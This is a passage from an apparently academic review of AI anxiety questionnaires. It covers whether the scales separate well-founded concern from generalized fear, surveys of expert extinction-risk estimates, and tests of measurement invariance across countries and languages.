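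A habit of agreeing can't easily explain all of this. It should have raised users' scores on everything, but users and non-users did not differ reliably in technophobia or in discomfort about interacting with AI. Users scored higher on fears about what AI does to society. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work has no reason to avoid it and many chances to notice what her employer could do with it. Similarly, Lemay and colleagues found that students who were more optimistic and innovative about technology scored higher only on the AIAS subscale about misuse and loss of control.

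Uğur and Dursun also ran a regression that took age, gender, marital status and employment into account, and there AI use no longer predicted general AI anxiety. This could mean that users are more anxious only because of who they are. But the regression is hard to rely on. Uğur and Dursun report that these variables and AI use together explain 8.3 percent of the variance, whereas the F statistic they give for the same model implies about 4 percent:

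R² = (5 × 9.41) / (5 × 9.41 + 1,145) = 0.039

Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the safest conclusion is that users in this sample were not less anxious than non-users.

Among the nursing students, AI anxiety did correlate negatively with AI use, as expected (−0.19). Even if that figure is right, the correlation is only about as strong as the weak positive one between AI anxiety and motivated learning in the original AIAS study.

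A UK study by the AISAS's developers found that its subscales differed in how they predicted how often people used AI and how much they intended to use it. One possible explanation is that stress from using AI discourages people while worry about jobs pushes them to practice, but the published summary doesn't give the sizes or directions of the effects. If some subscales predict more use and others predict less, the total score could be unrelated to use even though each kind of anxiety is related to it.

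A simple correlation would also miss a curved relationship between AI use and anxiety. For example, occasional users might be less anxious than both people who never use AI, who may find it strange, and heavy users, who may feel they can no longer work without it.

In these studies, "predict" mostly means that two answers from the same person were correlated. To find out whether anxiety keeps people away from AI, researchers would have to measure anxiety first and then record what people did over the following months, preferably from usage logs. They would also need to know who could choose whether to use AI, because an accountant whose firm has built it into its software will appear in the logs every day, however anxious she is.

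## Can a scale tell well-founded concern from generalized fear?

Even if researchers could remove the effects of temperament, dislike of AI and habitual agreement from an AI anxiety score, the score wouldn't show whether the anxiety was reasonable. A biologist who has watched a chatbot answer questions about dangerous viruses may be as afraid of AI-assisted weapons as someone who fears most things they read about.

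### Calibrated concern

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Researchers can also check the public's beliefs about common dangers against records. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg compared people's estimates of yearly deaths with the real numbers and found that the average person was about right, although individual answers varied enormously.

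Nobody can do this for human extinction, which happens once or never and would leave no one to compare the forecasts. Waiting to see doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI causes extinction in the next 50 years at 5 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, and both think the risk is the same every year. Their chances of ten safe years are:

0.95^(10/50) = 0.99 and 0.50^(10/50) = 0.87

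Ten years of survival would therefore be only about 1.14 times as likely under the first forecaster's estimate as under the second's (0.99 / 0.87), which is very weak evidence given how much the two disagree.

Concern about such an event can be calibrated only in a looser sense, meaning that its strength fits the likelihood and severity of the harm on current evidence and changes when the evidence does. Generalized fear does neither, and it may extend to threats unrelated to AI.

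Without a track record to check people's worries against, researchers have to look for other signs of calibration. A calibrated person should worry more about some AI harms than about others. Her worry about a harm should rise after bad news about it and fall after good news. It should also roughly match the probabilities she states, so if she thinks one of two equally bad harms is a hundred times likelier, she should not worry less about that one. Someone could pass all three tests and still be wrong, for example because she gets all her information from one bad website.

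A well-founded level of concern can also be low. A person who has studied AI and thinks the dangers are small will score low on an anxiety scale, and so will a person who has never thought about them. If the dangers are large, both are too calm, and a scale built to detect fear won't show that.

### When worry about misuse counts as blindness

The sociotechnical blindness subscale is the part of the AIAS that is worst at separating well-founded concern from generalized fear. A respondent who strongly agrees that she is afraid of AI being misused adds seven points to her anxiety score. The subscale is also misnamed, because its name implies that she has misunderstood something, but no item tests her understanding.

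Worry about AI misuse is worry about what people do with AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London (UCL) survey in which one AI researcher denied being worried about rogue superintelligence. The researcher worried about armed forces, profit-hungry corporations and others using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. Someone with that view would probably agree strongly with the AIAS item on misuse and so score higher for "blindness", despite naming the people responsible.

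Later papers repeat the label and sometimes make it stronger. Dönmez, Temiz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the AIAS to 207 oncology nurses in Istanbul and described the content of this subscale as "misconceptions about AI autonomy and malfunction". A nurse who is afraid that a dosing program will malfunction may have a misconception, or she may have seen one malfunction. Dönmez and colleagues recommend reducing anxiety through education that emphasizes ethical awareness and fosters positive, informed attitudes. That could help a nurse who has a misconception, but if she has seen the program malfunction, the hospital should repair it. The hospital can't tell from her AIAS score which of these is the case.

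The idea that concern comes from ignorance is common outside nursing too. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They conclude that the threat is low, citing forecasts of AI-caused extinction of 0.38 percent from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 3 percent from AI experts. Extinction is unlikely according to both forecasts, but a 3 percent chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 240 million deaths, so a person who worries about it has not necessarily misunderstood the numbers.

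Many AI researchers would take Hilliard's side. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). These researchers may well be right about much of the public, but a person can have bad reasons for fearing something that experts also consider possible. Experts also disagree about what the misunderstanding is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert says the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that catastrophe is impossible, and another says it is that catastrophe would come from rogue AI instead of from slow damage to society.

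### Three people with a score of 66

The following three people are invented, but their scores are all possible on the AIAS.

| Respondent | Learning | Jobs and dependence | Misuse and control | Human-like robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 8 | 24 | 28 | 6 | 66 |
| Diffusely uneasy person | 24 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 66 |
| Film viewer | 8 | 24 | 28 | 6 | 66 |

A safety researcher who tests AI systems for a living isn't bothered by learning to use a new one, so she answers 1 to all eight learning items. She answers 4 to the items on jobs and dependence and 2 to those on robots. She answers 7 to every item on misuse and control, which she works on every day.

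The uneasy person doesn't like the sound of AI but couldn't name a harm he expects from it. He answers 3 to nearly every item and 4 to the ones about robots. His total is the same as the researcher's, and both are slightly below the German average of 69.6. The researcher has the highest possible score on the four items about misuse and control but still counts as a little less anxious than the average adult, because those items account for only 24 of the 126 points between the lowest and highest possible totals.

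The subscales do separate these two. Her average answer on misuse and control is 7 and his is 3. That gap of 4 is well above the gap of about 1.7 that random error in Terzi's Turkish scores could plausibly produce between two people.

The third person has read nothing about AI research, but he has seen several films in which a computer network attacks the people who built it. He is good with gadgets and likes robots. He gives the same answers as the researcher to all 21 items. No scoring method can tell them apart, because any formula gives the same result for the same answers. A better factor analysis, a larger validation sample or separate subscale scores wouldn't help.

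The difference between them would show only if someone asked about something else. Suppose both read a convincing report that a new safeguard blocks most attempts to misuse AI. The researcher's answer on misuse might fall from 7 to 5, while the film viewer's stays at 7 because his fear never depended on how well safeguards work. His answer might also fall, in which case his concern is better founded than its origins suggest.

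### What experts believe

To judge whether concern is too strong or too weak, researchers need some idea of how much is warranted. Expert opinion, the obvious benchmark, is a poor one for extinction but more useful for some nearer harms.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. Another 661 researchers answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent and their average was 19.4 percent.

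Those results are the wrong way round. Every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the broader one, so the narrower one can't be more likely. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, which gives the 3.2-point gap between the averages a standard error of:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) = about 1.2

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made researchers think of a specific way things could go wrong. Each researcher saw only one of the questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers can't all be calibrated.

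AI Impacts, which ran the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that four different wordings all gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. This reasonably supports the claim that most researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how worried to be. Grace and colleagues themselves mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, with much lower estimates when it included example odds of rare events.

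Some researchers objected to the questions altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, doubted that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both sides seem right, since the survey is decent evidence of what researchers believe but weak evidence of what will happen.

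The UCL survey seems to contradict that claim. The UCL team asked researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3 percent of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. Karanam concludes that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

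A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already here and she can do something about it. Respondents to the UCL question named their main worry, while respondents to the 2023 question, including people who seldom think about the subject, estimated a probability. The UCL team also sorted related answers into separate categories. Adding alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) to existential risk (3.4 percent) gives at most 10.4 percent, which is still a small minority, or less if some answers fell into two categories. The UCL survey is good evidence that extinction is seldom researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that they consider it impossible.

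More recent estimates are mostly higher and vary at least as much. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios also notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, so their estimates differ partly because they are predicting different outcomes.

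Language models agree about existential risk from AI far more than researchers do. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models answered the broader question from the 2023 survey with a median of 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0 to 100 percent. The models' agreement doesn't mean they are calibrated, since they probably learned from much the same texts.

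*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed benchmark for harms short of extinction. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. The figure was 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than extinction, so these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the estimates above.

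Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarize what experts believe, are not calibrated frequencies, and should not be combined. The risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, that figure would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent.

Many experts in these surveys share the concern of someone who strongly agrees with the AIAS item on misuse. It is harder to judge whether a person's estimate of the chance of extinction is well-founded, because at least one serious researcher would probably agree with almost any estimate between 0% and 100%.

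### How lay people separate the risks

People do not rate all of AI's dangers alike, which suggests that public fear of AI is not all of one kind. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three University of Zurich experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

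Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them. This is good evidence against the idea that lay people simply fear AI as a whole, but it is evidence about groups. A test of generalized fear would need to identify the people who rate every danger 9 out of 10, and a few hundred of them would hardly change the averages.

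Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, that would make a threat to the survival of humanity about as bad as biased software. Perhaps most people gave both a high number, and the ten-point scale left them too little room to show a difference. Either way, researchers can't multiply these likelihood and impact ratings to work out how worried a participant ought to be.

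The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that these headlines made people take immediate harms less seriously. It is unclear whether the small shift was reasonable, because the headlines gave new information only to people who had not already heard the warnings.

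In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. The published comparison covers their judgements of capability, likelihood and impact, not how worried they felt. A person may consider extinction very unlikely and biased software almost certain, yet worry only about extinction.

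### Worry doesn't follow probability closely

Psychologists have long known that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their estimates of it. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when people rated both for the same hazard. *Risk as feelings* (Loewenstein et al., 2001) reviewed research from several fields and argued that emotional reactions to a risk often differ from people's own assessments of it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic et al.) similarly contrasts fast, instinctive reactions to danger with deliberate analysis.

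If most people's worry follows their probability estimates only loosely, a mismatch between the two is normal and therefore hard to use as a sign of generalized fear. Two insurance analysts might both give a serious AI-caused power failure a one in ten chance, and neither would be making a mistake if one felt calm about it and the other felt sick.

*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* reports a result that conflicts with Sjöberg's. In that study, 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 other people answered questions about a range of risks. Their worry depended largely on how probable they thought the risks were, and the experts gave lower probabilities than the others did. Different hazards may explain some of the conflict. Sjöberg suggests distinguishing abstract hazards from ones that people can see or feel, and an AI system escaping human control is a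 very abstract hazard.

Anxious people don't necessarily have distorted estimates of risk either. *What's the Risk?* found that people who worry a lot and people who worry little gave similar estimates of their chance of encountering a spider or a snake. The high worriers gave higher estimates only for everyday fear triggers, and the difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. So a generally anxious person may still judge the probability of an AI disaster sensibly, and the modest correlation between AI anxiety and anxiety symptoms can't show whether she does.

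There is better evidence that people who worry about one subject tend to worry about others. *The Relation between Self-Reported Worry and Annoyance from Air and Road Traffic* reports how worried people were about 13 sources of danger to their health or safety. All 78 pairs of worries were correlated, 76 of them at 0.45 or higher. Some of the sources are related, which explains part of this, but a general tendency to worry probably explains a good deal too.

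People's worries about different AI harms can be highly correlated even when each person worries more about the likelier harms. For example, three harms might be equally bad but have probabilities of 5, 20 and 60 percent. One woman rates her worry about them as 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and her more nervous brother rates his as 5, 6 and 7. Across many such pairs, people who worry more about one harm will worry more about the others, yet both siblings put the harms in the right order. Someone who answers 6, 6 and 6 doesn't distinguish between likely and unlikely harms. Researchers should therefore compare each person's answers about several harms, as well as comparing total scores between people.

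### Worry that helps and worry that harms

Psychologists have also argued over whether strong distress about climate change, a real danger, is a disorder or a sensible response. The answer depends partly on what a questionnaire asks. Clayton and Karazsia's Climate Change Anxiety Scale, published in 2020, asks whether thoughts about climate change interfere with activities such as sleep, concentration and work. A campaigner who worries about warming all day but sleeps and works well would score low on it but high on the Climate Change Worry Scale, which asks about the worrying itself. Climate researchers have long temperature records and tested models, a much better benchmark than AI researchers have, but neither questionnaire compares a person's worry with it.

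*Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19* (Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same disagreement over a scale of fear of COVID-19. The scale's developers found that scores rose with depression and anxiety, which suggested that high scores were a sign of a mental health problem. Another team then gave the scale to new people and found that high scorers were more likely to keep their distance from others and take similar precautions, so to that team the scale seemed to measure a useful emotion. Both results can be true of one scale, because someone who washes her hands carefully and someone who can't leave the house may both say that the virus makes them nervous.

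Solymosi and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking more questions. They surveyed about 1,100 people in ten British cities in May 2020, and 64 percent said they had worried about catching COVID-19. The researchers classified worriers as dysfunctional if worry or precautions had reduced their quality of life. Functional worriers took precautions, felt safer as a result and reported no reduction in quality of life. The dysfunctional group had the most negative emotions, while the functional worriers were doing slightly better than people who didn't worry at all. The groups did not differ in how well they complied with the lockdown rules.

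This is a clear improvement on a single fear score, and researchers could adapt it to AI. They would have to change the part about precautions, because people have less direct protection against a system someone else controls than a mask gives them against infection. A translator, for example, can only take steps such as learning a new trade or writing to her representative.

The classification separates worry that helps people from worry that harms them, whether or not the worry is accurate. A healthy young man who greatly overestimated his risk, wore a mask and felt fine would count as a functional worrier. A cancer patient who had good reason to be afraid, but whose fear made her miserable, would count as dysfunctional. The safety researcher could be in the cancer patient's position. If she can't sleep because of what she sees at work, she may need help sleeping, but that doesn't mean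 she is wrong about AI.

### The case for leaving accuracy out

Developers of these scales could fairly reply that they never claimed to measure whether people's fears are well founded. Clinicians find the GAD-7 useful without checking whether each patient's worries are justified. Wang and Wang studied how AI anxiety relates to motivation for learning, and fear may discourage a student from taking a course even if the fear is unfounded.

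This defense works for the items and for many of the studies that use them. It doesn't work for the name "sociotechnical blindness" or for the tradition of defining such fears as irrational, because both imply a judgment about whether the fears are accurate. Nor does it support reading high scores as a sign that people need correct information, since a scale that is neutral about whether a fear is justified can't show that the fear is mistaken. Renaming the subscale "concern about misuse and control" would make its name neutral without changing any published scores.

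### A study that could tell the difference

To distinguish a safety researcher's well-founded concern from a film viewer's generalized fear, a study would need to measure how likely people think harm from AI is, how much they worry about it, whether the worry impairs their daily lives, and how their answers change after new evidence. Researchers have tried most of these measures separately.

A scale needs separate questions about how likely people think a harm is and how much it worries them. *Predictors of perceived risk in first-degree relatives of patients with rheumatoid arthritis* asked people how likely they thought they were to develop the disease and, in another item, how far they agreed that they were worried about it. Questions about "concern" combine the two. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of AI researchers said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern,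 but Grace and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the answers whether the researchers considered it especially likely, especially disastrous or both.

Participants could answer both questions about, say, five AI harms and five unrelated ones, such as floods and house fires. Some of the AI questions should be answerable within a year, such as whether a country will report a certain number of frauds with cloned voices. Researchers could then grade those forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If the event did not happen, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.9² = 0.81, so lower is better. Half the participants should see example odds and half should not, because such examples can change people's estimates so much.

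The questions on impairment could come from Solymosi and colleagues, with sleep and work added.

Changes in concern are the hardest part to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people at Harvard estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment before and after an event with Soares. Soares argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

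This is roughly how calibrated people should behave, since newcomers had more to learn, but easily persuaded people would behave the same way. The moderator raised counterarguments, but everyone attended the same event, and no comparison group heard a talk arguing the opposite. The audience had also chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

A better design would randomly give participants a true report that is either alarming or reassuring about one particular harm. Their estimates of its likelihood should then change roughly according to Bayes' rule. Suppose a man gives the harm a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If he thinks the alarming report is twice as likely to appear if the harm is coming as if it isn't, his odds should become 2 to 4, or 33 percent. If he thinks the reassuring report is half as likely to appear if the harm is coming, they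 should become 1 to 8, or 11 percent. The direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers. Participants with calibrated concern should worry more after the alarming report and less after the reassuring one, mainly about the harm in the report. In people with generalized fear, worry might rise after either report, rise about unrelated harms such as floods as well, or not change at all.

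A participant whose answers don't change after reading a reassuring report may still have a good reason. For example, it may be sensible to ignore the report if an AI company wrote it. Researchers would therefore have to ask how credible each participant found the report. They would also have to ask about the harm again a month later, in case the report had only changed participants' mood. The forecasts that can be checked within a year would add some evidence about who thinks carefully, but someone who predicts next year's fraud figures well could still be badly wrong about extinction.

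## Can scores be compared across countries and languages?

The average AIAS score was 91.4 in the original Taiwanese survey and 69.6 in the German one. People in Taiwan may have been much more anxious about AI, or the two groups may have been equally anxious but answered differently because of how the items were worded or how people in each country use a seven-point scale. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the averages alone, so they have to test whether the items work the same way in both places.

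### The measurement model

Factor analysis treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × anxiety + error

Anxiety here means the underlying level that the items are meant to measure, which nobody observes directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when anxiety rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose anxiety is at the zero point of the chosen scale. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

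Suppose an item about jobs has a loading of 0.8 in two countries but an intercept of 2.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Someone with an anxiety level of 3 will answer 2.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 on average in the first country and 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9 in the second. The half-point gap comes entirely from the item's intercept. Perhaps a translator chose a stronger word, people in one country avoid the ends of the scale, or the law in one country makes it harder to dismiss workers.

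Loadings can differ too. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, two people whose anxiety differed by two units would give answers 1.6 points apart in the first country and 0.8 in the second.

To test measurement invariance, researchers fit the model to data from both countries at once, then require more of its parameters to be equal across the countries at each step. They check whether each step makes the fit noticeably worse. By a common convention, the CFI may fall by at most 0.010 and the RMSEA may rise by at most 0.015 per step.

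| Level | What must be equal across countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of the scale |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly anxiety is related to other things, such as use of AI |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of anxiety |
| Strict | The amount of random error in each item as well | The spread and precision of raw scores |

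Comparing average scores between Taiwan and Germany requires scalar invariance, which means that each item has the same loading and intercept in both countries. Many researchers accept a partial version, in which a few items may differ as long as at least two items per factor meet this requirement. Those items put both countries' scores on a common scale. With partial invariance, researchers should compare the anxiety levels that the model estimates, because the raw totals still include the items that differ.

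### Taiwan and Germany

Hajek and colleagues call the 21.8-point gap quite large (d = 0.68, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). They attribute it mainly to culture and the make-up of the samples. They suggest that fear of losing a job to AI may be more common in Taiwan because so many people there make or use new technology. The Taiwanese respondents were also much younger, and 39.2 percent of them said AI might replace the content of their work.

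The German data don't support the explanation based on age. Germans under 40 averaged about 68.3, slightly less than the whole German sample, so a younger German sample would have made the gap a little wider. The data don't support an explanation based on sex either. About 65 percent of the Taiwanese respondents were men, and German men scored lower than German women (65.5 against 73.6), so a German sample with that share of men would also have averaged about 68.3. The highest average for any group that Hajek and colleagues list is 76.9, for divorced people and for people with little education, far below 91.4. Age may affect scores differently in Taiwan, and the samples also differed in ways that nobody measured.

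The gap of 21.8 points may reflect cultural differences, differences in measurement, or both. It amounts to only about one point on each of the 21 items. Nobody has estimated the effect of the translation, but if we assume that it alone lowered every German answer by half a point, it would account for 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 points, nearly half the gap, and the remaining effect size would be about 0.35.

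The German wording gives some reason to suspect such an effect. The word *Angst*, which can mean either fear or anxiety, appears in 19 of the 21 items. It translates both "makes me anxious" in the eight learning items and "I am afraid" in the ten items on jobs, dependence, misuse and control. The English item about reading a manual uses "makes me anxious", which might describe slight unease. The German item uses *Ich habe Angst davor*, roughly "I am afraid of" reading the manual, and someone who is only uneasy may reject that as too strong. Other changes could have the opposite effect. It is easier to agree that AI "could" replace jobs, the wording in the German item, than that it "will".

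The repeated use of *Angst* also helps explain why the learning items form their own factor. In English, part of the reason might be that they share a phrase the other items lack. In German, nearly all the items share a key word and the learning items still form a separate factor, so their content must explain most of the separation.

Hajek and colleagues had the scale carefully translated. Two translators worked independently, two others translated the agreed version back into English, and three of the researchers checked that the meaning was equivalent. But the pretest, with 34 people, was used only to check the distribution of answers. This could reveal an item that everyone answered the same way, but not whether people understood an item differently from its English counterpart.

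It isn't clear in which language the Taiwanese respondents read the scale. Hajek and colleagues write that Wang and Wang developed and validated it in English. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a study of support from chatbots, says the scale was developed and validated with Chinese populations. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* reports translating the scale into Chinese, which suggests that the researchers started from the English items. An online survey in Taiwan was more likely to be in Chinese than in English. If so, the published English items are a translation, and the German version was translated from that translation.

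A uniform shift in the answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Hajek and colleagues also report scores at three points of each distribution:

| Point in the distribution | Taiwan | Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 58 | 22 | 36 |
| Median | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 112 | 18 |

The gap is twice as large at the bottom because so many Germans chose "strongly disagree" for nearly every item. If translation had lowered every answer by the same amount, the gap would be about the same at all three points, or smaller at the bottom, where scores can't fall below 21. The Germans who answered this way may include calm people, inattentive people, and people who felt uneasy about AI but would not call the feeling *Angst*.

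The Taiwanese results were published in 2019 and the German data are from January 2025, so some of the gap could also reflect a change over time rather than a difference between countries.

### Factor structure within one country

Researchers have reproduced the scale's four factors in Turkish, Persian and German, which is evidence that the items group similarly in each language. Each study analyzed only one country, so the results don't show that the loadings or intercepts are equal across languages.

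A good fit in one country reveals little about averages. Suppose a computer error had added one point to every German answer, and the scale went up to 8 to allow for it. The German average would rise from 69.6 to 90.6, nearly the same as Taiwan's. The correlations between the items and the CFI of 0.955 would not change, because adding a constant to an item doesn't affect how it varies with the others. This kind of confirmatory factor analysis therefore couldn't detect the error.

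No one appears to have published a joint test of the AIAS across countries. Such a test would need only the raw answers from two existing surveys that used the same items and answer options.

Even that minimum is not always met within one country. Turkish researchers use two versions of the AIAS. *Clinical learning experiences and artificial intelligence–related anxiety among midwifery students* used Terzi's version, which has 21 items with seven answer options. Derin (2026), in *Curriculum satisfaction and pre-service teachers’ social–emotional competencies*, used a version with 16 items and five options. The 550 future teachers in Derin's study averaged 51.2, or 3.2 per item, while the working teachers in Terzi's study averaged 2.98 per item. The two figures look similar, but they come from different scales. To compare them, we can calculate how far each average lies between the lowest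 and highest possible answers:

(3.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.55 and (2.98 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.33

The future teachers were much more anxious by this measure. The converted figures are still only a rough guide, because the shorter version lacks five items and people may not use five response options the way they would use seven.

The answer labels also vary. German respondents answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while participants in *Attitudes towards AI counseling* answered on one from "not at all" to "completely". A person who is slightly afraid that AI will take jobs might choose 5 on the first scale because she agrees with the statement, but 2 or 3 on the second because she is only a little afraid.

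### Joint tests of related scales

In 2025, Talik, Talik and Grassini tested the AIAS-4, Grassini's four-item scale of favorable attitudes, on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. The single factor fit well in all three countries, so the scale had configural invariance. When the researchers made the loadings equal across countries, the RMSEA rose by 0.031, about twice the limit. They achieved partial metric invariance by letting the loading vary for the item stating that AI is positive for humanity. Scalar invariance clearly failed, as the CFI fell by 0.025 and the RMSEA rose by 0.060. They advise against comparing general attitudes toward AI between these countries.

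The scalar test may have been too strict. Its model has 17 degrees of freedom, two more than equal loadings and intercepts would normally produce. One possible reason is that the model also assumed the same average attitude in all three countries, in which case a real difference in attitude would have counted as misfit. But the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggest that the items really don't work in the same way:

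| Item | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three items but 1.31 points higher on the fourth, about future use. If Americans differed only in having a more favorable attitude toward AI, the gaps should be similar, because all four items are closely related to that attitude. Perhaps Americans expect to use AI whether they like it or not, for instance because their employers have already bought it. The Polish and British averages for the whole scale are almost identical, at 5.46 and 5.48, but only because Poles scored higher on two items and Britons on the other two.

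Talik and colleagues recommend leaving out the item on humanity in studies across countries. This may help researchers compare correlations, but judging by the table, it wouldn't make the averages comparable, because the item on future use has the most uneven gaps. Translation can't explain the differences between the UK and the US, because both groups answered in English.

Scalar invariance is possible for a scale about AI. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues tested a five-item scale of confidence in learning to use AI on nearly 13,800 adults in 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and South Africa. The CFI fell by 0.001 when they made the loadings equal and by another 0.009 when they made the intercepts equal, so the scale narrowly met the limit for scalar invariance. Strict invariance failed, with a further fall of 0.021. Even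 before they made anything equal, the RMSEA was 0.109, which is above the usual limit of 0.06 and slightly above the relaxed limit of 0.10 that they adopted because of the many groups.

Invariance is probably easier to achieve for the confidence scale than for an anxiety scale. All five of its items begin with "I'm confident in my ability to" and are about understanding, learning or applying AI. The AIAS covers jobs, misuse and robots as well, and people's answers about these may depend more on their country's labor market or on how much they trust its police. The confidence scale achieved strict invariance across five samples from Finland, where everyone answered in Finnish, so differences in country and language do seem to make invariance harder to achieve.

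Even when a scale has scalar invariance, country averages can differ because of who was sampled. On a range of 5 to 35, the Brazilian sample averaged 28.7 and the Japanese sample 19.3. Oksanen and colleagues warn that their Brazilian and South African samples included too many educated people with good access to technology. Some of the gap between Brazil and Japan may therefore come from sampling.

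Invariance tests also can't detect a shift that affects all the items alike. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.8 and a translation lowers every intercept by 0.5. The answers will be the same as if the translation were perfect and everyone's anxiety were 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 units lower, so the model attributes the shift to anxiety. This matters for the German AIAS because *Angst* appears in almost every item. A joint test of the Taiwanese and German answers could find scalar invariance even if the word had lowered the German average.

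### One factor in China

The Chinese version of the Threats of AI scale may fail at the first level, configural invariance. The German original had four factors, one for each function of AI (recognizing, predicting, recommending and deciding). Cai and colleagues analyzed the answers of 654 people in China and found a single factor for each of the three topics (lending, hiring and medicine). They then tested the one-factor model on another 1,483 people.

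Cai and colleagues say the one-factor model fit best, but they don't report how well a four-factor model fit the same answers. The one-factor model's fit was mixed. Its CFI was 0.93 or 0.94 for each topic, which is acceptable by the looser convention, but its RMSEA was between 0.116 and 0.121, well above their own limit of 0.08. A single factor may therefore be too simple to describe the Chinese answers.

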